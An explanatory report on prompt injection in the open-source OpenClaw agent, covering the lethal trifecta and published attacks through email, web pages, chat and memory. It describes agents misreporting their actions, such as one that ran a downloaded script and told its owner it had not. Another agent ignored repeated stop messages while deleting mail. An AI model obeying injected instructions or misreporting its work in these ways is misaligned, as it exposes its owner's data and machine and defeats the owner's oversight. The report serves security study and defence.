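# Prompt injection in OpenClaw and Peter Steinberger's position on it

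## Why is OpenClaw called an example of the "lethal trifecta"?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal AI agent, which means it connects a language model to tools that let it run commands and send messages. Users install it on their own computer and give it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. A long-running process called the Gateway links the chat apps, the tools and the model. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The agent can also run on a schedule and work through a standing list of tasks unsupervised.

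Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages. The project then changed names several times. Simon Willison used its files to date the changes in *11 posts tagged "openclaw"*. Clawdbot became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw on 30 January. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. A foundation would take over the project, which he promised would "stay open and independent". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would continue to support it, as Mijares Torres reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026).

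Most of the argument about OpenClaw uses terms from the critic Willison, who founded the open-source data tool Datasette. He helped to coin "prompt injection" in 2022 and "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page the agent has opened as a single sequence of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described this input as "glued together" and concluded that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Chat formats do label who wrote each part, and developers train models to give those labels weight. But this training is a weaker safeguard than an access check. The model may ignore an order in a stranger's email, and usually nothing outside the model forces it to.

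In a prompt injection attack, the model follows text supplied by an attacker as if it were an instruction from the user. The attack is indirect when the text is in material that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Willison took the name from SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for data.

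OpenClaw approximates a boundary between outside text and the rest of the model's input by wrapping the outside text in markers that label its source as external. It also strips out character strings that some self-hosted models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. According to the project's documentation page *Prompt injection*, this stripping closes one specific bypass and does not replace any of the other controls.

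OpenClaw can also be compromised without prompt injection. If the Gateway accepts connections from the open internet without proper authentication, an intruder can give it orders directly. The remedy is ordinary access control. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway on a regular installation accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. (Container images accept connections more widely by default.) These controls do little against indirect injection, because the request to read the hostile page comes from the owner.

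A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches OpenClaw a task. A malicious skill differs from other prompt injection attacks because the user chooses to install it, and its scripts can steal without influencing the model, much as a trojan does. The distinction isn't sharp, since the skill's written instructions also influence the model.

An agent can also do damage by mistake, without any attack. In February 2026 a user, Summer Yue, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent running out of room for text replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail. She messaged it several times from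 her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer. Willison has since treated accidents like this and prompt injection as separate safety problems, and he worries more about prompt injection.

### The three parts, and one inbox

Willison's post of 16 June 2025 lists three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text the agent reads that someone other than its user could have written. If a system has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch private data and send it out, a step known as exfiltration.

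OpenClaw's standard tools come close to supplying the trifecta on their own. In February 2026, the tools listed by Willison's copy included ones for reading and writing files, running shell commands, searching the web, fetching pages and controlling a browser. Users then connect their mail and chat accounts. The security company Palo Alto Networks, in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), said the things the agent needs to work as designed include passwords, API keys and browser cookies. Untrusted content comes in through web pages, emails, attachments and group chats. Data can leave through email, shell commands and a message tool that can, by default, send across different chat services. Some tools do both, such as page fetching, which brings in a stranger's text and can send private data out in the requested address.

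All this depends on the installation, because users can switch tools off. The maintainers advise leaving the web tools off for tool-enabled agents unless they are needed. But OpenClaw became popular as an assistant with access to mail and the web.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's unread email. The model calls the mail tool, which adds the text of every message to the same sequence as the user's request. In one message, a stranger asks the assistant to find a certain private file and send it to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, it uses the file tool to read the file into the sequence, emails the contents with the mail tool, and then writes the summary. The user has authorised the agent to make all of these calls, and the attacker needed only the user's email address.

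The trifecta describes what happens when a model complies with injected instructions. Willison wrote in 2025 that there was a "very good chance" a model would comply, but models have improved since. Irarrázaval (2026) reported in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that more than 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret file from an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6.

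Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a very similar inbox attack, which Meta's engineers stop by removing one part at a time. The first option is to remove untrusted content by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, so the stranger's message never reaches the model. The user then loses summaries of all other mail, which for many people is the mail that most needs summarising. A trusted friend can also still forward a hostile message. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, judged untrusted content difficult to remove because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. OpenClaw's maintainers suggest a compromise in which a separate reader agent without tools summarises the mail and passes the summary to the main agent. This helps, though the summary still derives from the attacker's words.

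Removing private data works in Meta's version because the agent runs in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive. A real inbox assistant cannot avoid private data, since the inbox is itself private. The user can keep the agent away from files and passwords, which blocks the request for the private file but also prevents any task that needs those files. The other emails remain exposed, and they may include password resets.

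The remaining option is to restrict how data can leave. Meta lets the agent send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Injected text may still steer the model, but the file stays where it is. The user loses an assistant that can answer mail unattended and use the web freely, because requests for pages can carry data too. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, considers this by far the easiest part to restrict without making the system much less useful, but it is still difficult. Anthropic had barred its Claude chat app from opening addresses that the model composed itself, yet in July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul, a researcher, still got a user's name out through the sequence of existing links the model followed. Anthropic has since closed that route.

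### Willison's warning of January 2026

Willison applied the idea to OpenClaw on 30 January 2026, when the project was two months old and had over 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) called OpenClaw his current pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after NASA had repeatedly flown shuttles with seals that its engineers knew were defective. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people grow more willing to accept a known risk each time it does no harm. Willison expected OpenClaw's users to keep taking bigger risks in the same way "until something terrible happens".

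His main example was Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. A user joins by sending the agent a link to a skill. The skill adds a task to the agent's heartbeat, OpenClaw's list of recurring tasks, telling it to fetch a file from Moltbook's website every four hours or more and follow the instructions in it. Ordinary prompt injection works only if the model mistakes an outsider's text for its user's wishes, but a Moltbook user has already told the agent to obey whatever the site serves. Anyone who controls the site, legitimately or after a break-in, can therefore instruct every agent that has joined. Posts are also a risk. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security firm Irregular, pointed out that the agent can edit its own heartbeat file. If a hostile post is copied into that file, the system afterwards treats it as a standing order from the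 owner.

Willison also noted that people were buying Mac Minis, Apple's small desktop computers, to run OpenClaw without risking their main machine, but were still connecting it to their private email and data. A separate computer protects the files on the main one, but the agent can still open the email account, so the attack in the inbox example would work the same way on a Mac Mini.

Willison's post is a forecast and cites no theft from an OpenClaw user. He had not yet dared to install the software, though he was running it in a Docker container two days later. He granted that the newest models were better at refusing malicious instructions, but said they were still "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". He thought the most promising solution was CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, but had found no convincing implementation of it. In August 2026 he recalled his related prediction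 that coding agents would have a Challenger disaster that year, and wrote that he would very much like to be proved wrong.

### What the trifecta leaves out

The trifecta covers only data theft. If the stranger's email asks the agent to delete the inbox instead of sending a file, cutting off outside communication does not help, because nothing has to leave the machine. The attack needs only untrusted content and an agent with the power to act. Yue's accident shows that an OpenClaw agent with ordinary mail access can do this sort of damage. Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that the risks outside his model include some "even nastier" ones.

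He thought at first that Meta's Rule of Two filled this gap. The rule allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The important addition is "change state", which covers deleting, buying and overwriting. Under this rule, the inbox deletion involves all three properties, because the inbox is sensitive and deleting mail changes its state.

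Willison soon found a fault in this too, writing in a passage added to *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", although it can do harm without access to private data. The objection matters less if "sensitive systems" is read broadly, because most things worth destroying then count as sensitive and the rule covers attacks on them. The rule would still miss harm such as an agent reading a public forum and flooding it with spam on a stranger's instruction. Meta states that the rule is not sufficient protection against spam or agents' mistakes, so Yue's case falls outside both models. Irregular restates the trifecta more broadly still, as authority, exposure and action, to include irreversible acts and lasting changes to the agent's instructions.

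Palo Alto Networks proposed persistent memory as a fourth capability. OpenClaw keeps notes between conversations, and the company's analysts argued that it stores web text, user commands and the output of skills together, with no record of how far to trust each. An attacker could then plant harmless-looking fragments that the agent combines into an instruction days later. The analysts called memory an "accelerant", which is more accurate than "fourth condition" because they did not demonstrate the attack and, as the inbox example shows, theft does not require memory. But memory does weaken the Rule of Two, because Meta counts the three properties per session and assumes that each new session starts with a clean context. An agent can save an instruction on Monday, in a session with no way to send data out, and follow it on Friday in a session that has one.

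## What have attacks on OpenClaw achieved?

Researchers have shown repeatedly that one email or web page can give an attacker control of the computer that runs OpenClaw. They ran almost all of these attacks on their own test machines. Criminals have also targeted real users, mainly by publishing malicious skills, but few if any confirmed losses came from indirect prompt injection.

Several of the researchers work for HiddenLayer, Imperva, IronCore Labs and Lakera, which sell security products and gain when readers worry about AI agents. That is more a reason to check which model and settings the researchers used, and how much help the attacker had, than to doubt that the attacks worked.

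### Email

The most detailed public attacks come from the blog series BrokenClaw, by the pseudonymous author veganmosfet. In February 2026, *BrokenClaw Part 1* showed that an email could run an attacker's code on the owner's computer without any action by the owner. The attack used the Gmail hook, an optional feature that passes each new email to the agent. With default settings, the hook starts a separate sub-agent that can use all of OpenClaw's tools outside any sandbox. The email got this sub-agent to download the attacker's files into a folder that the Gateway searches for plugins (add-on modules), and then to restart the Gateway. The restarted Gateway found the new plugin and ran it with the owner's permissions, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

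The attack worked with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then among the strongest models. Both spotted ordinary injection attempts very reliably and refused to run code that looked malicious, so veganmosfet had to write a different email for each. But the models only had to fetch the code, which they did without reading it, and the Gateway then ran it automatically.

veganmosfet thought one weakness was how OpenClaw passed the email to the model. The Gmail hook put the whole email, surrounded by warnings, in a message with the "user" role. Chat formats use this role for the person's requests, and it carries more authority than the "tool" role, which is used for the results that tools return. veganmosfet asked the project to use the tool role instead. As a simple way to do this, veganmosfet suggested that the hook send a fixed request to check the mailbox, and the agent would then fetch the email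 with a tool.

The project does not appear to have answered this request publicly. It did change the markers around outside text, which since version 2026.2.21-2 have carried a random code that an attacker cannot guess. The attack still worked, because the model accepted imitation markers without the code. veganmosfet was careful not to call any of this a bug. OpenClaw had behaved as designed and documented, and its security policy excludes prompt injection.

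Changing the role would not have been enough, as veganmosfet had warned. In March, *BrokenClaw Part 3* (veganmosfet, 2026) tested version 2026.3.2 with Opus 4.6 and no hook. The owner asked the agent to summarize the mail, and the agent fetched it with a mail tool, so the attacker's text arrived in the tool role. The agent still downloaded and ran a script, then told the owner that it had not run it.

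In *BrokenClaw Part 2*, veganmosfet (2026) also got around confining the sub-agent that reads the mail, because its summary still reaches the main agent and can carry an instruction with it. The project now recommends a stricter version of its reader agent, described in OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers*, which has almost no tools and gets a new sandbox for each email. By default its summary is not announced anywhere, which narrows the route veganmosfet used but makes the summaries less convenient to read. The setup wizard does not create this reader, so owners have to configure it themselves.

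The series has continued with newer models. In May, *BrokenClaw Part 6* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported two tests in which GPT-5.5 was made to run untrusted code, one with an email and one with a web page. In June, *BrokenClaw Part 7* (veganmosfet, 2026) described a test of version 2026.6.1 with Claude Opus 4.8, in which the agent was asked to summarise new emails. The attack succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. In the other two, the agent found the hidden code and refused to run it.

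That 80% measures how often one finished attack works when repeated. It excludes the failed drafts, so it does not contradict Irarrázaval's contest, in which no email succeeded. A skilled attacker who can practise on a private copy of OpenClaw has a much better chance than a stranger sending guesses.

### Web pages

McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at HiddenLayer described an attack on OpenClaw in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (3 February 2026). The attack began when a user asked the agent to summarise a web page. Text in the page got the agent to run a command that downloaded a script from HiddenLayer's server. The script added instructions to the agent's heartbeat file, which lists its recurring tasks.

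OpenClaw includes that file in the model's standing instructions at the start of each new session, and by default the agent works through the list every 30 minutes. From then on, the agent regularly checked HiddenLayer's server for new instructions. One of these made it send out the owner's API keys and access tokens, which OpenClaw kept in an unencrypted file. The user had asked only for a summary and never saw a request to approve a command.

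The researchers used default settings, with no sandbox. They did not state the OpenClaw version or the model, so it is hard to judge how easily the page would have worked against the best models, even those available at the time. The finding about persistence depends less on the model, because text in the heartbeat file counts as a standing instruction from the owner.

HiddenLayer mainly criticized OpenClaw for leaving almost every security decision to the model, including which files to change and which commands to run. The project has since taken some of those decisions away from the model. According to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, version 2026.4.20 stopped a compromised model from changing a range of protected settings, including the sandbox policy and the list of active plugins. But the heartbeat list in HiddenLayer's attack was an ordinary file in the agent's workspace,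 not one of these settings. OpenClaw's sandbox is also still off by default.

Less tailored attacks through web pages succeed much less often. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw 2026.3.24 on a real server with working test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. They hid malicious instructions in an online programming tutorial and asked the agent to follow the tutorial. All 50 attempts failed against four of the five models, and 20% succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used fixed templates, not adaptive attacks, so these rates are closer to what an attacker would get without studying the target first.

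### Chat messages

Users often pass things on to their agent from other people. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes what can happen when one of these is a contact card. The attacker sends the card to the owner, who forwards it to the agent, perhaps to have the person looked up online. The malicious instruction is in a part of the contact's name that the chat app does not display. OpenClaw pasted the full name into the owner's message without marking it as untrusted, and the agent downloaded and ran a script from Imperva's server. (The script was harmless and only created an empty file.)

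The same approach worked with vCards, a common file format for contacts, and with the labels on shared locations. Imperva used a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro and did not use a sandbox. An instruction hidden in an image failed. Imperva thinks this was probably because developers had already trained models against that well-known trick.

Imperva reported its findings to the project before publishing them. Version 2026.4.23 moved contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the owner's message and into a separate block marked as untrusted, so the model no longer receives a stranger's text in these fields as if the owner had typed it. But the model still reads that text and can still obey it, and veganmosfet's emails succeeded even though OpenClaw had marked them as untrusted.

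A fix of this kind also protects only the routes it covers. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20* (2026) reports a similar fault in earlier versions, which recorded the output of some scheduled tasks as trusted even when a message from an outside service had triggered the task. Developers have to label text correctly on every route by which it can reach the model, and each new integration adds another route.

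Of the routes Zhao and colleagues tested, the agent was most vulnerable in group chats. They posted instructions to it in WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack groups, and all 15 attempts against each of the five models succeeded. Group chats accounted for 15 of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6, the most resistant model. The attack worked even when the sender had never paired with the agent and could not message it privately.

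Zhao and colleagues traced this partly to the same cause veganmosfet had identified. OpenClaw gave group messages the user role, while emails fetched by a tool had the tool role. Email attacks succeeded only 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. The comparison supports veganmosfet's request but is not a clean test, because the group messages also addressed the agent directly, while the emails had to divert it from another task.

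The group-chat result reflects access control as much as prompt injection. The agent used the default policy of the time, which let any member of a group talk to it. An allowlist of the members who may give it orders would have stopped these attacks. The project's current advice for groups includes having the agent respond only when someone mentions it, but that would not have stopped them because the attack messages mentioned the agent.

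### Memory

In a laboratory test, the security company Lakera carried out an attack that went from a Discord channel, through the agent's memory, to control of the machine. A Discord user without administrator rights could trigger the last step. The agent itself was running with full administrator rights, which made the result worse than it would have been on a more restricted account.

A failed attack can also leave something in an agent's memory. Walsh's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (August 2026) describes tests that began at IronCore Labs in early April. Walsh sent many kinds of malicious email to an OpenClaw agent that used GPT-5.4 to summarise new mail every hour. None of these direct attacks worked. The agent flagged many of the messages as suspicious and left any decision to the owner.

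But the agent also copied parts of the emails into its daily notes and left out the warnings. Over several days and further emails, some of this text reached the long-term memory files that OpenClaw loads into every session. The agent then treated the attacker as someone whose instructions it should follow. A later email got it to forward all of the owner's new mail to the attacker, and it gave the owner no sign of this.

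This is close to the delayed attack that Palo Alto Networks had warned about but not demonstrated. It took patience, and Walsh had access to the agent's logs, which a real attacker would lack, and could see in them why earlier attempts at the final step had failed. The hourly summaries also gave the owner several chances to notice that something was wrong. But deleting the suspicious emails would not have helped, because the notes would have remained. Walsh recommends that owners review the memory files regularly and that developers make agents ask before saving anything new. Walsh mentions no fix by the project in the post.

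Walsh also complained that every published attack on OpenClaw used an unnamed, older or open-source model. This is a fair criticism of HiddenLayer's post but not of BrokenClaw, which named its models and switched to new ones as they came out.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted text changes an agent's behaviour. The researchers connected OpenClaw to real Gmail and Stripe accounts and tried to get it to do 12 harmful things, such as leaking private data or issuing improper refunds. Across four models, attacks succeeded on average 24.6% of the time with clean files and 74.4% of the time when the researchers attacked through the agent's memory. For Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 10.0% to 44.2%. The researchers planted the text by prompting the agent themselves, so the figures are better evidence of how far an agent trusts its own notes than of how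 easily a stranger could alter them.

They also tried telling the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing these files. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%. But the rule made the agent safer mainly by nearly stopping it from learning, since the share of legitimate changes that got through also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13%, depending on the model.

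### Harm to real users

MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases in February, all of them the work of researchers. One used HiddenLayer's web page, and another used a test skill with a hidden malicious prompt. The other two exploited weak access control. One involved control panels that owners had left open to the internet, and the other a flaw that let an attacker take over the agent when its owner clicked a link. MITRE rated prompt injection as "Demonstrated". It gave its "Realized" rating, for techniques that attackers have used in real attacks, to others such as tampering with the software supply chain.

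McCauley and colleagues found more than 17,000 Gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. About a third of the exposed servers were running versions older than the fix for the one-click flaw. They did not report how many of these an intruder had entered, so their figures don't measure harm.

The clearest criminal activity involves skills. McCauley and colleagues reported that several skills on ClawHub, a public repository, contained instructions for OpenClaw to download Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other personal information from Macs. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, two of which carried Mac malware of this type. Neither report gives the number of victims.

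Prompt injection played a part in one real attack involving OpenClaw, but the system attacked was Cline, a separate AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports posted on GitHub. Willison (2026) explained in *6th March 2026* that the agent could run shell commands and that its prompt included the title of each report, which anyone could write. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that an attacker put an instruction in a title on 28 January and then exploited several further weaknesses to get into Cline's release process. On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw.

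That version was available for about eight hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Krebs on Security put the number of affected systems in the thousands. The copy of OpenClaw it installed was unmodified. Cline said the release delivered no malicious code, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rated the overall impact as low. Still, the attacker had installed an agent with broad access on the computers of people who had not asked for it.

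None of these reports documents a theft from a real OpenClaw user through a hostile email, web page or chat message. The best-known loss, Yue's deleted email, involved no attacker. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, since an owner attacked the way Walsh's test user was would have seen nothing unusual after the forwarding began. Criminals may also find it easier to steal through malicious skills.

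## What does Steinberger concede, and what does he dispute?

Steinberger concedes that nobody has solved prompt injection, but he disputes that this makes OpenClaw unusually dangerous. He thinks owners who follow the project's documentation run a much smaller risk than critics suggest. He set out most of this position in February 2026, shortly before announcing that he was joining OpenAI, in an interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for OpenClaw*, Lex Fridman Podcast). He told Fridman that prompt injection was "unsolved" but that people had tried it on his own bot and failed.

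### The Discord bot

Around the start of January 2026, Steinberger put an OpenClaw agent into a public channel on the chat service Discord, where people could watch him work with it. OpenClaw had no sandbox yet, and he had told the agent in its prompt to listen only to him. The critical blog flyingpenguin later pointed out, in *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw*, that this one sentence was the agent's only access control.

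Steinberger kept one file private as a test, the "soul" file that gives the bot its personality. People tried to extract it with prompt injection, and he said the bot "would laugh at them". He credited newer models' training to recognise such attempts. He said attackers now had to work much harder, but success was "still possible".

The story is some evidence that a model can turn away casual attackers. But Steinberger did not tell Fridman how many people tried, how skilled they were or which model the bot used, and there is no published log of the attempts. He retold the story in an interview that OpenAI released on 25 February, the date given in Wallstreetcn's *The Father of OpenClaw* (2026). According to a summary of that interview on the site stellar-moments, Steinberger shut the bot down and went to sleep, but a background service he had forgotten about restarted it, and by morning it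 had answered 800 messages. It is unknown how many of those were attacks.

The test also covered only one file and one kind of attack. The attackers were strangers messaging a bot whose prompt told it to ignore strangers. An agent has more reason to pay attention to an email or web page that its owner asked it to read.

One file stayed safe, but the agent did not keep everything else private. According to OpenClaw's documentation of 7 January, a friendly tester asked the agent on its first day to list the owner's home directory, and it posted the whole folder structure to a group chat. The maintainers concluded that even innocent-looking requests can leak sensitive information.

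Irarrázaval's email contest is better evidence for Steinberger's point than Steinberger's own story, which nobody can check for flaws. Irarrázaval counted the emails and the senders (more than 2,000 people), named the model, published the agent's security instructions and listed what had gone wrong. Around the 500th email, for example, the agent noted in its memory that the emails were probably part of a coordinated security exercise. When it read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval had to change the setup.

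### Exposed Gateways

Many of the early security reports came from people who had put the Gateway's web interface on the public internet. This annoyed Steinberger, who told Fridman that he was "screaming in the docs, don't do that". He had meant the interface for debugging on the owner's own machine. But he accepted that the reports counted as vulnerabilities, because he had made the insecure setting possible. He said it took him a while to accept "that's how the game works".

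He was right to accept it, because many OpenClaw users did not read security documentation, as HiddenLayer's count of exposed Gateways suggests. Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, also placed some of the responsibility on the software. It wrote that OpenClaw launched with limited security controls, and it listed gaps in access control and authentication among its key concerns.

In early May, Steinberger published figures on OpenClaw's security reports in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The project had received 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April. Maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They had closed 95 of the 109 marked critical. His examples of bad reports included complaints that the agent runs commands and that someone who already has the access token can misuse it.

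The figures support his complaint about the quality of the reports, although the project itself decides which ones are invalid. By the same figures, maintainers published more than 500 advisories in under four months. Steinberger acknowledged that these included real bugs, such as authentication flaws and sandbox escapes. Some of these bugs could have exposed even owners who followed the documentation carefully.

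Steinberger told Fridman that if owners keep OpenClaw on a private network, "that whole risk profile falls away". A private network does remove the risk from intruders who connect to the Gateway, but the agent still reads email, which can contain injected prompts.

### If only the owner talks to the agent

Steinberger also said the risk is "much, much smaller" if only the owner talks to the agent. This is largely true for attacks through chat messages, such as the group-chat attacks by Zhao and colleagues. The restriction gives much less protection against attacks through email, which veganmosfet used, or web pages, because the attacker doesn't have to talk to the agent.

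Steinberger addressed this gap in April at the AI Engineer Europe conference. According to the organiser's summary of the talk, *State of the Claw* (AI Engineer, 2026), he said stronger models had become better at handling a single piece of website or email text clearly marked as untrusted. He acknowledged that someone who can interact with an agent repeatedly and without restriction may still find a way in.

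But an attacker can do the repeated part on a private copy of OpenClaw and then send the owner a single email.

### The comparison with coding agents

Steinberger thought critics were exaggerating for attention when they called OpenClaw the scariest project ever. He compared using it to running Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, with their permission prompts switched off. He said every engineer he knew worked that way because it was the only way to get things done.

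The comparison is fair about the agent's power over the machine, but the two kinds of agent differ in what they read. A developer usually gives a coding agent one project and starts each task, while an OpenClaw agent may read mail and chats all day, even when its owner is asleep.

Coding agents are also a poor standard of safety. Krebs on Security reported that the agent the attacker manipulated at Cline was a Claude coding session. Comparing OpenClaw with coding agents therefore supports Steinberger's claim that OpenClaw is not unique, but it does not show that either is safe with its permission prompts off.

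### Moltbook and inexperienced users

Steinberger was least worried about Moltbook, the social network for agents, which he called art and "the finest slop". He agreed that the site was completely insecure, but said the worst an intruder could do was post more slop from someone else's account. "There's nothing private in there," he said. Fridman replied that it could leak API keys. Steinberger responded by dismissing a post in which an agent appeared to reveal its owner's security number, saying that a person had prompted the agent to write it and the number was not real.

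That addresses one fake leak, but not the keys or Willison's objection, which was about the instructions agents take from Moltbook rather than what the site stores.

Steinberger was much more cautious about who should use OpenClaw. Newcomers to the project's Discord server were asking him what a terminal was, and he told Fridman that anyone who had to ask "shouldn't use it". He said people who understood the risks could configure it so that "nothing really bad can happen", but everyone else should perhaps wait until the project had worked more things out. Newcomers installed it anyway, and he promised that security would be his next focus.

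This is a large concession, since it means OpenClaw was unsuitable for many of the people installing it. The project has since made installation easier. According to OpenClaw's blog, it has a new macOS installer, and version 2.0 grew partly out of a push for simpler setup. Easier installation will attract more of the people Steinberger advised to wait, so the default settings matter more than they did in February.

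In a video interview for GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Steinberger described choosing those defaults as a "hard game" of balancing convenience against being safe enough. When the maintainers tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, users complained. GitHub published the interview in late August or later but filmed it about six months into the project, so it reflects his views from around May.

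### What the project has put in writing

Before OpenClaw became famous, its maintainers acknowledged in the documentation of 7 January that there is no "perfectly secure" setup and that prompt injection "is not solved". They advised owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to trust the model last. They also advised owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage that would follow.

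Steinberger repeated the main point under his own name at the end of January, in OpenClaw's post *Introducing OpenClaw* (2026), which is signed "Peter". He called prompt injection "an industry-wide unsolved problem" and described security as the project's top priority.

The security policy covers only which reports the maintainers will treat as vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. The line history of OpenClaw's policy (2026) dates its "Out of Scope" section to 30 January. In February the list included "Prompt injection attacks", along with exposure to the public internet and any use that the documentation advises against. There is a reasonable case for excluding prompt injection, because the maintainers do not train the models and cannot patch a model's susceptibility to it as they could a broken password check.

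But some defences against prompt injection are in OpenClaw's own code. After Imperva's report, the maintainers changed how contact names reach the model, which suggests that a blanket exclusion was too broad. OpenClaw's later wording excludes only prompt injection that doesn't get past a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary. The maintainers still list reports of such attacks among common false positives, which they typically close without changing any code.

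Whether a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability therefore depends largely on which boundaries the owner has switched on. With the sandbox off, as it is by default, a hostile email may cause the agent to run a command on the owner's machine without crossing any boundary the policy covers. The maintainers can then close a report of the attack as expected behaviour, even though the owner has lost control of the computer. The number of published advisories is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable OpenClaw is to prompt injection.

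The project published a broader plan in May, in a post on OpenClaw's blog called *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*. *OpenClaw outlines its security roadmap* (codepipelines, 2026) lists the post under 17 May. The plan has five parts, some finished and others still experimental.

| Part of the plan | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| File boundaries | A shared code library stops plugins from accidentally writing outside their own folder | It is not a sandbox, and a plugin with shell access can still run any command |
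| Network control | OpenClaw's traffic goes through a proxy that the owner configures | Some traffic can bypass it, including traffic from other programs that the agent starts |
| Plugin trust | ClawHub attaches scan results to each release and blocks malicious ones | Scanners make mistakes, and users can install plugins from elsewhere |
| Command approvals | OpenClaw looks for dangerous commands hidden inside other commands | Deciding when to ask the owner is harder, and work on it is experimental |
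| Code analysis | 148 rules search code changes for repeats of earlier bugs | It mainly catches kinds of bug that the project already knows |

The post never mentions prompt injection by name, but two parts of the plan could limit what an injected instruction achieves. A proxy can block exfiltration if the owner restricts it to a short list of destinations. The post's example is less strict, since it blocks an address on the owner's machine but allows an ordinary public website, and an attacker's server could also be an ordinary public website.

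Command approvals could help more directly, because they would let the owner decide whether the action should happen at all. The maintainers admitted that approval requests currently arrive faster than anyone can read them, so users turn them off. Steinberger had told Fridman that working this way was normal among engineers. The post ends with a refusal to promise "risk-free agents" and the claim that anyone who does promise them "is selling something, or has not shipped enough yet".

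### After Steinberger joined OpenAI

Steinberger's view of the risk has changed little since he joined OpenAI, though he now states parts of it more fully. At the April conference he described the three parts of the lethal trifecta himself and argued that every powerful agent faces this tradeoff, a clearer concession than he made to Fridman. In May he wrote that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins "is safe by default".

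His emphasis depends on the audience. A TED talk of his and the recording of the conference talk both came out on 17 April. Latent Space's *The Two Sides of OpenClaw* (2026) contrasted the inspiring story he told the general public with the more sober one he told engineers, including the claim that at least 20% of contributed skills were malicious.

Steinberger has also become more critical of researchers. In May he mainly criticized *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had disabled guardrails, given the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, and run them without a sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. He wrote that OpenClaw is built for "one trusted person per agent" and that anyone who shares an agent with untrusted people also shares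 its access to tools.

Disabled guardrails and administrator rights are good reasons to doubt that the results apply to an ordinary installation. The missing sandbox is not a good reason, because OpenClaw runs commands directly on the owner's machine by default. Steinberger's objection does not apply to HiddenLayer's web page attack, which used the default settings.

Steinberger has a stake in the argument, as the security companies do. He created OpenClaw, and at OpenAI he runs Claw Labs, a team that works on product improvements shared with the project. But the project has done much of the security work he promised in February. OpenClaw's blog reports an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, arranged through OpenAI, and an optional mode that reviews commands before they run. OpenAI combines sandboxing, automatic review and monitoring when it runs similar persistent agents, which is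 more protection than OpenClaw gives new users by default.

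## Do stronger models and sandboxing make OpenClaw safe enough?

Stronger models and sandboxing make OpenClaw much safer, but not safe enough to run unsupervised with access to a private mailbox and permission to send from it. A stronger model makes successful attacks rarer, but skilled attackers still get past strong models. A sandbox keeps the attacker away from most of the owner's computer, but it does not protect the accounts the owner has connected.

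### Advice on choosing a model

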